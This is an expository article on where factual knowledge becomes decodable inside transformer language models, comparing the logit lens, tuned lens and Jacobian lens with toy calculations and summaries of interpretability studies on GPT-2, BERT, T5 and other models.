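# Comparing where knowledge appears inside different transformer models: vocabulary projections and output probabilities

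## Transformer designs, factual knowledge and the ways to read it

A transformer, the dominant design for language models, is a neural network that represents a text as a sequence of vectors and revises those vectors in a series of layers. Given the words "The capital of Uganda is", a competent model assigns a high probability to "Kampala". The prompt does not contain that word, so the association must come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such models, want to know at what depth in the layers the answer appears, and whether that depth is similar in models of different design. The result depends on how they define "appears" and how they measure it.

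### From prompt to prediction in a decoder-only model

GPT models are decoder-only, which means they predict text from left to right, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and a program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies two of these models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, which have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. Suppose the tokenizer keeps every word of the Uganda prompt whole, so that the prompt fills five positions. Rarer names are split into several tokens, so the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".

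An embedding matrix supplies a starting vector for each token. From then on the model keeps one vector per position, and the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is the hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$. Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each part adds its output to what is already there:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. The last hidden state equals the embedding plus everything the blocks have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream and described it as a channel through which the layers communicate. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative, and they saw hints that some components do this. An answer that is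 visible in a middle layer may therefore no longer be visible in the last one.

Attention moves information between positions. At the position of "is", each attention head (one of several units that work in parallel) computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds up transformed copies of the states at those positions, scaled by the weights. A mask sets the weights of all later positions to zero, so the state at "Uganda" can draw on "The capital of" but not on "is". The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In GPT-2 the MLP receives the stream after attention has added its part, while GPT-J computes both parts in parallel from the same input, so "layer 10" refers to a slightly different sequence of operations in each model.

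After the last layer the model turns the vector at "is" into a prediction. A final normalization brings the vector to a standard scale. The unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ that holds one vector per vocabulary token, then gives each token a score, its logit. Finally the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_N^{L}), \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w}}$$

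$N$ is the last position, $L$ the last layer, and $p(v)$ the probability that token $v$ comes next. Many papers leave normalization out of their equations. Elhage and colleagues justify this by arguing that one can merge it into the neighbouring weights, up to a scaling factor that varies with the input. The omission is harmless when describing how a model runs, but it matters more when applying the unembedding to a vector from the middle of the network, because that vector's scale may be quite different.

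### Encoder-only and encoder-decoder models

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced BERT, an encoder-only model. Its attention has no left-to-right mask, so every position draws on the words on both sides. Ordinary next-word training would be pointless because information about the target word could reach its own prediction through the layers. Instead, the training procedure selects 15% of the tokens at random, and the model predicts the originals. The procedure replaces 80% of the selected tokens with a special mask token and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. In a second training task, the model predicts whether one passage follows another, which doesn't involve predicting words from a vocabulary.

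For BERT, the Uganda query reads "The capital of Uganda is", a mask token, and a full stop. BERT predicts the missing word from the final hidden state at the mask, whereas a decoder-only model predicts it from the state one position earlier, at "is". BERT's state therefore starts from the embedding of a placeholder, and the decoder-only model's from the embedding of a common verb. The designs can still be similar in other respects. Devlin and colleagues gave the smaller BERT the same size as OpenAI's first GPT model and describe the two architectures as nearly identical apart from the attention mask.

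*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) presents T5, which has two stacks of layers, an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the output. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the attention patterns. Input positions attend to one another in both directions. Each output position attends to itself, to earlier output positions and, through cross-attention, to the whole encoded input. T5 predicts words only from the final decoder block, through an unembedding that shares its weights with the input embedding. No encoder state passes through the unembedding directly, so whatever the encoder contributes to "Kampala" reaches the output through cross-attention and the decoder's own layers. This leaves some doubt about what "depth" should mean in such a model.

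T5 also has a different training objective. Training replaces random spans of a text with markers called sentinels and teaches the decoder to produce the missing spans with sentinels between them. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) points out that every training target therefore begins with a sentinel, and that a T5 model with only this training has never had to produce natural text. A nonsense answer to the bare Uganda prompt is therefore little evidence about whether T5 holds the fact. A fairer test puts a sentinel in the gap or uses a version of T5 trained further as an ordinary language model.

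### Facts as subject, relation and object

Studies of factual recall mostly treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Uganda, has-capital, Kampala). *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) uses this format, which it describes as common in both theoretical and empirical work. It also makes a frequent simplification, allowing the subject several tokens but the object exactly one, so that the probability of the answer is a single number. Real answers can take several tokens. Geva and colleagues, who call the object the attribute, count the first predicted token as the answer, so "Wash" stands for "Washington".

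They also kept only the queries that the model answered correctly (1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J) from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements. Their results therefore describe successful recall and don't cover facts that a model stores but fails to produce.

### Four meanings of "where knowledge forms"

The phrase "where knowledge appears" can refer to where the weights store a fact, where the computation retrieves it, where it first becomes decodable, or where it comes to determine the output. These can be four different places, and the experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J are a good illustration because they address all four.

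A model stores knowledge in its weights, which stay the same whatever the prompt. Many researchers think the MLPs act as key-value memories, in which the first matrix detects a pattern such as "Uganda" in the incoming state and the second writes associated content into the residual stream. Geva and colleagues tested what the MLPs contribute at the last token of the subject. They projected the hidden state there onto the vocabulary, took the fifty top-scoring tokens, and measured what share of them appeared among the less common words of Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers the share was close to 50%. When they zeroed the output of early MLPs in GPT-2, ten layers at a time, the share at layer 40 fell by about 88%. Zeroing attention instead reduced it by less than 30%.

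That looks like good evidence for storage in early MLPs, but some attention heads appear to store facts too. The same study found heads whose weights map the subject straight to the right attribute, in 30.2% of the cases where GPT-2's attention produced the answer and 39.3% for GPT-J. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) presents a more radical alternative. It describes a one-layer transformer, trained on random pairings of subjects and attributes, in which the subject embeddings held the facts and the MLP selected the attribute that the relation called for. With suitably re-initialized embeddings, the frozen MLP handled entirely new pairings without further training, so it is unlikely to have stored the facts itself. The setting is artificial, so the experiment shows that this arrangement is possible, but not how far large models use it.

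To find where retrieval happens during a run, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to other positions, over a window of neighbouring layers, and measured how the probability of the answer changed. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut that probability by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words at earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. From this and related tests, they inferred that early MLPs first enrich the state at the subject with many associated attributes, then information about the relation travels to the last position, and finally attention heads there extract the attribute that fits. If GPT-2 handles the Uganda prompt like the prompts they tested, the state at "Uganda" accumulates many attributes of the country well before "is" receives anything that singles out the capital.

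*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) treats much of this sequence as the standard account, with the refinement that several mechanisms contribute additively to recall. To the extent that this is right, there is no single layer where retrieval happens.

Whether a fact can be decoded depends on the readout, the procedure that turns a model's states or outputs into scores for possible answers. A fact becomes decodable at the first layer where a given readout can recover it. The result also depends on which vector is read. Geva and colleagues found that in 68.2% of GPT-2 queries, projecting the output of at least one attention block at the last position onto the vocabulary put the model's eventual answer in first place. In the subject's hidden state at those same points, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average. Both vectors carried information about the answer,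 but a search limited to top-ranked words would have missed it in the hidden state. A failure to decode a fact does not show that the information is absent. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, may have low accuracy only because it is too simple. Projection has a similar weakness. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that it only approximates what a vector encodes, especially in early layers.

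Barez and colleagues note that a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) distinguishes observing a network from intervening in it. Projections, probes and final probabilities are all observations, so they can't establish whether a state controls the answer. That requires changing the state and seeing whether the answer changes. The kind of change also matters, because blocking attention shows where information travels, while restoring a hidden state in a damaged run shows where it sits.

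Suppose a projection first ranks "Kampala" highest at layer 30 of a 48-layer model. This shows that the answer can be decoded at layer 30, at that position, with that readout. The weights that store the fact could be in layer 5, attention could have retrieved it at layer 27, and later layers might still have been able to change the top-ranked answer.

### Two models without common coordinates

Differences in size, vocabulary and training objective make models harder to compare. The smaller BERT has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers; the larger has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. Vectors of different lengths cannot be subtracted from each other, and layer 12 is the end of the smaller model but the middle of the larger. Dividing a layer's index by the number of layers gives its relative depth, but two models may not do the same processing at the same relative depth. BERT's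 vocabulary has 30,000 tokens and GPT-2's has about 50,000, so "Kampala" may be a single token in one and several in the other. Their training objectives also differ, as described above, so their hidden states serve different purposes.

Even models of equal width can represent the same information in different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues observe that, layer normalization aside, one can rotate a model's residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the model's behaviour. The original and rotated models would give the same answers, but their hidden states would have different coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports, however, that individual coordinates do have some special significance in trained models, and provisionally attributes this to the Adam optimizer, which rescales its updates separately for each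 dimension. Even so, this does not show which coordinates in one model correspond to which in another. Barez and colleagues describe the same problem within a single training run, where a probe fitted at one checkpoint performs worse at the next.

Statistical measures can compare how similar two models' representations are overall, and some of them are unaffected by rotation. They do not show whether either model has reached a particular answer yet, such as "Kampala". For that, researchers need a scale on which individual answers have a place. Words are the obvious candidate, since every model here ends by scoring them.

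One way to compare knowledge in different transformers is vocabulary projection, the term Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* for methods that apply a model's unembedding to its intermediate states. The logit lens is the simplest of these methods. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the result, because the unembedding rotates with it. The other way is to use output scores, which come only from the final layer's token probabilities. Projection gives results for each layer, but it assumes that the unembedding, which normally receives only the final layer's state, also gives meaningful results for states from the middle of the network. Output scores don't need this assumption, but they contain no information about depth.

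## Applying a model's own output layer to its intermediate states

The logit lens takes the operation that turns a model's last hidden state into a prediction and applies it to an earlier hidden state. For the state at the last position $N$ after layer $\ell$, it computes

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_N^{\ell})\right)$$

The normalization and unembedding are the ones the model uses after its last layer $L$. Each layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and at layer $L$ these are the model's output probabilities. The method needs no training or labelled examples. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced it in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. Researchers still use it widely, though they have since learned much about when its results are misleading.

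### Setting the later layers to zero

Because layers only add to the residual stream, the final state is the state after layer $\ell$ plus all later updates:

$$h_N^{L} = h_N^{\ell} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\left(a_N^{k} + m_N^{k}\right)$$

Setting the sum of the later layers' outputs to zero before the final normalization gives the logit lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) derive it this way in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* for "pre-LayerNorm" models, in which each block normalizes its own copy of the residual stream and leaves the stream itself unnormalized. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing transformer, describes applying the lens at layer $\ell$ of such a model as an intervention, equivalent to zeroing the output of every later attention block and MLP and letting the model run to the end. The resulting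 prediction therefore assumes that "nothing more is added to the residual stream" (*What do your logits know?*, 2026), a condition the model never runs under in training or in use.

The lens, which applies the output layer to an intermediate state, can favor a token that the model does not output. Suppose a model has two-dimensional states, no normalization, and three tokens with unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "Rome" and (−1, −1) for "the". The prompt asks for the capital of France, and the state after layer $\ell$ is (0.5, 1.5). Each logit is the dot product of the state with a token's vector, which gives 0.5 for Paris, 1.5 for Rome and −2 for "the". The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.26, 0.72 and 0.02, so the lens ranks Rome first. The remaining layers then add (2, −0.5), which makes the final state (2.5, 1), and the model answers Paris with a probability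 of about 0.82.

### Choices that change the reading

Two papers that both report a "logit lens" may have computed different things. The final normalization is the most common source of variation. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the vector's own entries, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are vectors the model learns. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies it by $\gamma$, with no mean subtraction and no $\beta$.

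LayerNorm's division by a positive number rescales all logits together, so it changes the probabilities but not the ranking. Multiplying by $\gamma$ can change the ranking because it gives some coordinates more weight than others. The bias $\beta$ adds the same vector, $W_U\beta$, to the logits for every prompt and at every layer. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) relates this bias in GPT-2 and BERT to word frequency, so a reading that includes it may favour some words for reasons unrelated to the state. nostalgebraist left out both $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, applied the full final LayerNorm, which is closer to usual practice today.

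Normalization can change which words rank highest in a real model too. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, projected states in GPT-2 medium just before and just after the LayerNorm that precedes attention. At layer 15, function words such as "the" lost the most probability and content words such as "Microsoft" gained the most. This LayerNorm is internal and has its own learned weights, so the final one may not have the same effect.

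A researcher also has to choose which token position to read. The lens estimates the next token at whatever position it is applied to, so a good reading would be "is" at "Uganda" and "Kampala" only at "is". States at the subject can still be informative. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, in which the layer-20 state at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Neither is a natural next word there, so the ranking looks more like a list of associations than a prediction. If the answer has several tokens, the lens can rank only the first. Within a layer, a researcher can also read the stream before attention or before the MLP, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does in studying how models count characters.

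One can also project only what a single block adds, without the running sum. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this direct logit attribution and distinguishes it from the logit lens. The two methods can disagree. Katz and Belinkov gave GPT-2 small a story about Mary and John in which John hands a drink to someone, and the model should answer "Mary". Projected alone, the output of one late attention block ranked "John" first and gave "Mary" around 2%. Projecting the stream after that output was added gave "Mary" almost 93%.

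The toy model shows how much each choice matters. The RMSNorm rows use a $\gamma$ of one in both coordinates.

| Vector multiplied by the unembedding | Paris | Rome | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| State after layer ℓ, (0.5, 1.5) | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| The same state after RMSNorm | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| The same state after RMSNorm, plus a bias of (1, 0) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Update from the later layers alone, (2, −0.5) | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
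| Final state, (2.5, 1) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Final state after RMSNorm | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

With the bias included, Paris leads at layer $\ell$, although nothing about the state has changed.

Readings of single blocks need more care than readings of the running sum. Katz and Belinkov found that directly projecting vectors from inside an attention head gave words unrelated to the model's output. The words made sense only when they first multiplied the vectors by the matrix that maps the head's result back into the stream. Small vectors are also easy to misread, because their projections resemble that of the zero vector. *Backward Lens* (2024) reports this for gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust weights, and suggests rescaling vectors before projecting them.

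Normalization also makes it hard to say how much one block contributed, since the divisor depends on the whole sum. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared direct logit attribution with the change in logits after subtracting a head's output from the final state. In a GPT-2 model with its LayerNorm intact, the attribution estimates were off by about 49% of the true effect on average. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) repeated its lens results with an intervention that avoids this problem and found differences only in magnitude. Single-block projections may therefore be a fair guide to which components push towards an answer, but a poor measure of the size of their effects.

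### The first observations on GPT-2

nostalgebraist mostly describes the version of GPT-2 with about 1.5 billion parameters, which has 48 layers and states of 1,600 numbers. The main example was a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. After them came shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones, though some of these phases were sometimes missing. After "an aut" the model leaned at first towards "oreceptor" and later moved to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175" it went from "million" to a comma, and never reached the correct "billion". The token that the model finally chose was usually near the top of the ranking by the middle layers, and the later layers mostly adjusted the order and the probabilities.

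The early layers almost never resembled the input. After a single layer, the distribution was already closer to the final output than to the input, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how badly one probability distribution approximates another. nostalgebraist speculated that GPT-2 turns its input into predictions almost at once and then refines them.

Readers of the post pointed out that KL divergence isn't a true distance, since its value changes when the two distributions are swapped. When nostalgebraist measured against the input instead, the jump after the first layer was much smaller, and the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000. The revised post therefore supports only the weaker claim that the input drops out of the top guesses quickly but leaves traces.

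In the most puzzling case, the text used the phrase "when people say plasma" once and then repeated its first words, so the model only had to copy the last one. It did so correctly, but "plasma" ranked low until the very last layers. Barez and colleagues describe the same pattern in recent work on induction, which is the continuation of a sequence seen earlier in the text. They find that the distribution may stay flat through the early and middle layers and settle only in the last few.

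Kongmanee saw a similar convergence on ordinary text in a smaller, 12-layer GPT-2. In a separate test, a model had to answer questions from several documents. More layers separated the first correct top guess from the final, stable one when the relevant document was in the middle of the input than when it came first or last. The layer at which an answer "appears" therefore depends on the model, the prompt, and whether one counts the first time the answer ranks top or the point from which it stays there.

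### From a reading to a claim about the model

A lens reading is correct as a calculation of what the output layer gives when applied to an intermediate state. People usually want to make a stronger claim, such as that what the model has computed by that layer favours Rome as the answer, and this requires a further argument.

1. The lens ranks Rome first at layer $\ell$.
2. Intermediate and final states share coordinates, so the direction that stands for Rome at the last layer also stands for Rome at layer $\ell$.
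3. Later layers refine the guess and do not re-encode it.
4. Normalization affects the state at layer $\ell$ in the same way as it affects the final state.
5. Therefore the model favours Rome at layer $\ell$.

nostalgebraist saw that shared coordinates are not guaranteed. A model could rotate its states at every layer, undo the rotation before doing anything else, and give exactly the same answers as GPT-2, while the lens produced gibberish. In the toy model, suppose layer $\ell$ stores (0.5, 1.5) turned by a right angle, as (−1.5, 0.5). The lens now puts "the" first with 0.59. A later layer can restore the original state by adding (2, 1), and no information is lost.

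Skip connections, which let each layer add to the stream, make such an extreme change of coordinates unlikely. A layer that adds nothing leaves the coordinates as they are, whereas undoing a quarter turn takes an update about 1.4 times as long as the state itself. nostalgebraist adds that weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Skip connections and weight decay discourage large changes without ruling them out, and a model can still change its coordinates gradually over many layers.

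There is good evidence that models change coordinates between layers. Belrose and colleagues compared which coordinates of the hidden states vary together at each layer of Pythia 12B. Two outlier coordinates that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. With those removed, the difference between layers grew smoothly with the distance between them, and across models the last layer often differed sharply from the ones before it. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) calls the logit lens's failure at middle layers well documented. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which studies Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, reports that the logit lens gives uninterpretable readings in earlier layers where the Jacobian lens, a method that corrects for changing coordinates, finds meaningful words. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, says the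 assumption of shared coordinates often holds for the residual stream but is less safe for vectors inside a block.

The failures differ from model to model, which matters when comparing designs. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top-ranked token was often the input token in more than half the layers, which nostalgebraist rarely saw in GPT-2. The same formula seems to extract different kinds of information from these models.

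It is harder to tell whether later layers refine or re-encode, because the lens can give identical results in both cases. In the earlier example, the update (2, −0.5) moves the state (0.5, 1.5) from favoring Rome to favoring Paris. If the later layers add that update only for prompts about France, then Rome was ahead at the intermediate state and the later layers changed the prediction. If they add it for every prompt, the state (0.5, 1.5) always leads to Paris, the later layers contribute no information about France, and Rome came first only because the lens replaces a constant update with zero. Belrose and colleagues call the choice of zero "somewhat arbitrary" because a network may come to rely on the average of its later updates. They also measured a systematic preference for certain tokens in lens readings, which their tuned lens, an affine map fitted for each layer, is meant to correct.

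Some models seem to drop an answer they had already reached. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) gave models prompts that contained wrong worked examples. According to the summary in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), accuracy peaked at intermediate layers and then declined. *Overthinking the Truth* traced part of the decline to a few attention heads that copy the false answers. Removing those heads recovered much of the lost accuracy, so the effect was not just a product of the lens. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran with Llama-3.1-8B, one participant wrote a list of gendered pairs ending in "pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the output settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This is only one prompt, but it looks like a naturally occurring case of the Rome and Paris example.

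Intermediate states may also contain words that were never candidates for the next token. When a prompt told Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the Jacobian lens readings in the middle layers included words such as "thoughts" and "halfway". The number that came next appeared only in the last few layers. If a middle layer ranks "France" first, France may therefore be an intermediate step in the computation rather than an early guess at the next token.

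LayerNorm and RMSNorm both divide by the size of the state, which usually changes with depth. In the toy model, RMSNorm turns the Rome coordinate of 1.5 into 1.34 at layer $\ell$, but the same 1.5 becomes only 0.79 in the larger final state. The lens thus makes an early contribution look stronger than it will be by the end. The learned $\gamma$ also comes from training on final states, not intermediate ones. Outlier coordinates that are present in an intermediate layer but absent from the last can also dominate the divisor.

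The lens can still be useful, because its premises can hold well enough for a particular purpose. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the plain lens with tuned lenses on 100 prompts from a set of yes/no questions and found no significant effect on its conclusions, though it calls the check exploratory and used a single random seed. Comparing two fixed labels may be an easy case, since any bias that raises both equally cancels out. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, uses the lens only on the last ten layers, where the readings are legible. It treats those readings as a sign that something is decodable, without making a claim about cause.

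### Why a failed reading shows less than a correct one

When the lens ranks the right answer first at an intermediate layer, the state has a larger component along that answer's output direction than along any other token's (leaving the bias aside). *Overthinking the Truth* argues that this result is more informative than a successful probe, because the answer lies along a direction the model itself later decodes from. High lens accuracy implies that a probe could succeed too, but the converse does not hold.

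This is partly because a probe can learn patterns from its own training labels. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained small neural networks to name an object's colour from hidden states in six models. The right colour was among the top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time, but probes trained on shuffled labels did at least as well, because there are so few common colours that guessing those is enough. The logit lens has no fitted parameters, so it can't learn this shortcut. A constant bias towards one word can still produce a correct reading, as the table showed for Paris, so a correct reading is convincing only if the top word changes when the prompt does.

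The lens can also miss information that the state contains, as it did with the rotated state in the toy model. Suppose the toy model also has a third coordinate that is zero in all three unembedding vectors, with a value of +1 for prompts about France and −1 for prompts about Italy. The state (0.5, 1.5, 1) still gives Rome 0.72. A later MLP can add 2 to the Paris coordinate when the third coordinate is +1 and leave the state unchanged when it is −1. The state at layer $\ell$ then already determines the answer, but the lens doesn't show it. In a real model few directions are completely invisible to the lens, because there are far more tokens than dimensions, but a direction may shift thousands of logits slightly without bringing the answer near the top. Something like this must have happened with "plasma", which GPT-2 retained well enough to copy even though it ranked low in nearly every layer.

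*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) is one of the few papers to measure this asymmetry. It used the lens to track whether a model had already committed to an answer at each step of its written reasoning. It then checked the results with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a second prompt and lets the model put its content into words. Over 8,864 steps, the two methods agreed 75.6% of the time at middle layers. In the other 24.4%, Patchscopes found an answer that the lens missed, and the reverse almost never happened. This figure probably overstates how much the lens misses. The disagreement was about as large at the final layer, where the lens matches the model's own output more than 99% of the time. Patchscopes runs the state through further layers, so some of the answers it finds may come from that extra computation.

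Nadaf's results need a similar caution. In ten combinations of task and model, adding a suitable vector to the residual stream made the model give the right answer, though the lens did not find that answer at any layer of the unmodified run. The nonlinear probes recovered it in five of the ten. For country capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, the lens had the right token in its top ten for at most 5.6% of prompts, against 39.6% for the best probe. But the 5.6% came from the last layer, where the lens is the model's output, so the model was rarely about to name the capital. The case therefore shows that the model held information it did not use. It is weaker evidence that the lens misses answers the model is producing.

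Even a correct reading of an intermediate state does not establish that the state causes the model's behaviour. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) placed 482 fitted lenses throughout a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They found that the components where a behaviour was most visible were not necessarily those where intervening changed it most.

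## Correcting the projection with fitted maps

The logit lens treats every layer as if it used the coordinates of the last one. In the toy model, the state (0.5, 1.5) at layer $\ell$ gives Rome 0.72 and Paris 0.26, but the model's final answer is Paris. Suppose that layer $\ell$ stores its two coordinates in swapped order, Rome first and Paris second. The state then represents 0.5 for Rome and 1.5 for Paris. Swapping the coordinates before applying the unembedding gives Paris 0.72 and Rome 0.26, so the model already favoured Paris at layer $\ell$. The model's later update, (2, −0.5), is the sum of (1, −1), which restores the usual order, and (1, 0.5), which raises Paris from 0.72 to 0.82.

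An apparent change of answer may therefore be only a change of coordinates, and telling the two apart requires comparing many states. If layer $\ell$ swaps its coordinates, its states will tend to have a large first coordinate on prompts that the model goes on to answer with "Rome". Researchers use such patterns to estimate a map from each layer's states to the last layer's coordinates, then apply the unembedding. The tuned lens gets this map by training, and the Jacobian lens gets it from derivatives.

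### Training a map to match the final output

Belrose and colleagues arrived at the tuned lens in two steps. The logit lens puts zero in place of everything the later layers add, so they first replaced the zero with a constant vector $b_\ell$ learned from data. If the later layers of the toy model add (2, −0.5) on every prompt, $b_\ell$ becomes that vector and the lens gives Paris 0.82. They then introduced a matrix $A_\ell$ to correct for changed coordinates. In the swapped case it exchanges the two entries. The matrix and the constant together form an affine map, which they call a translator:

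$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)\right)$$

Each layer has its own translator, and training leaves the model unchanged. The model runs over ordinary text, and at each position the researcher records the state at layer $\ell$ and the model's final distribution over the vocabulary. The translator, followed by the model's own normalization and unembedding, turns the state into a second distribution. Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to reduce the KL divergence between the two distributions. Training starts from the identity matrix, which gives the plain logit lens, and Belrose and colleagues ran it for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. A full set of translators took them less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. The translator learns to match the model's own predictions, whether or not they are correct, so if the model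 would continue the Uganda prompt with "Nairobi", the translator learns to produce "Nairobi".

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" (2023) argues for the method by first measuring how biased the logit lens is, using models that are small by current standards. For every token, the paper averages the probability that the lens gives it over a large sample of text, and does the same for the model's final output. An unbiased lens would give the same averages even if it were wrong about individual prompts. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two sets of averages was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M differ from those of the much larger Pythia 12B by 0.0068 bits on this measure. A bias this large undermines any claim that a model is "changing its mind" between layers. If the lens undervalues "Paris" at every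 early layer whatever the prompt, the later rise of "Paris" is predictable and isn't evidence of what the model knows about France. The tuned lens had a much lower bias.

The tuned lens also had lower perplexity than the logit lens. Perplexity measures how uncertain predictions are about the token that actually comes next, and a perplexity of 20 corresponds to guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. nostalgebraist had tried to make the logit lens work on GPT-Neo by keeping the model's last layer and skipping only the layers before it, with partial success. Belrose and colleagues compared the logit and tuned lenses on BLOOM 560M, with and without the last layer. The tuned lens had substantially lower perplexity either way, so its benefit has a different source from that of the extra layer.

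A lens can predict well without relying on the same features as the model. To check this, Belrose and colleagues searched layer 18 of Pythia 410M for the directions that mattered most to the tuned lens. They removed each direction by setting every state's component along it to the dataset average, and measured how much the lens's output changed. Then they removed the same direction inside the model, ran the remaining layers, and measured the change in the model's output. The two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In Pythia 160M, they also replaced each state's components along the ten most influential directions with those from another text. The resulting changes in the lens's and the model's outputs were more similar in direction at later layers, and the tuned lens matched the model somewhat better than the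 logit lens did throughout.

### Taking the map from the model's derivatives

The Jacobian lens needs no training. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, defines it by what would happen to the final states if one changed the state at layer $\ell$ very slightly. For a given text the answer is a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in coordinate $i$ of a final state per unit of change in coordinate $j$ of the intermediate state. A change at position $t$ can affect the final state at that position and, through attention, at every later position $t'$. The lens averages over all of these:

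$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_{t}^{\ell}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h)\right)$$

The average covers the positions $t$ in a text, the positions $t'$ from $t$ onward, and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens that resemble pretraining data. This gives one square matrix per layer. A derivative from a single text reflects both the model's general tendency to say a word and how that text uses the word. Averaging is meant to keep only the general tendency. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers used the second-to-last layer as the target because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

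When $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens. The Jacobian lens approaches this case near the end of the network. Because layers add to the residual stream, the Jacobian for a single position is the identity plus the derivatives of what the later layers add, and few layers remain. The formula has no constant term, since the derivative of a constant is zero. An update that is the same for every prompt therefore doesn't change the Jacobian lens, whereas the tuned lens includes it in $b_\ell$.

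In the toy model, the three lenses give different results for the same state. The last two rows use the extra coordinate from the previous section, which is +1 for prompts about France and −1 for prompts about Italy. A later MLP turns this coordinate into support for Paris. The two kinds of prompt are equally common.

| What the later layers do | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
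| Add (2, −0.5) on every prompt | Rome 0.72 | Paris 0.82 | Rome 0.72 |
| Swap the two coordinates | Rome 0.72 | Paris 0.72 | Paris 0.72 |
| Add 2 to Paris for France, with a slope of 2 at +1 and 0 at −1 | Rome 0.72 | Paris 0.73 | Paris and Rome 0.50 each |
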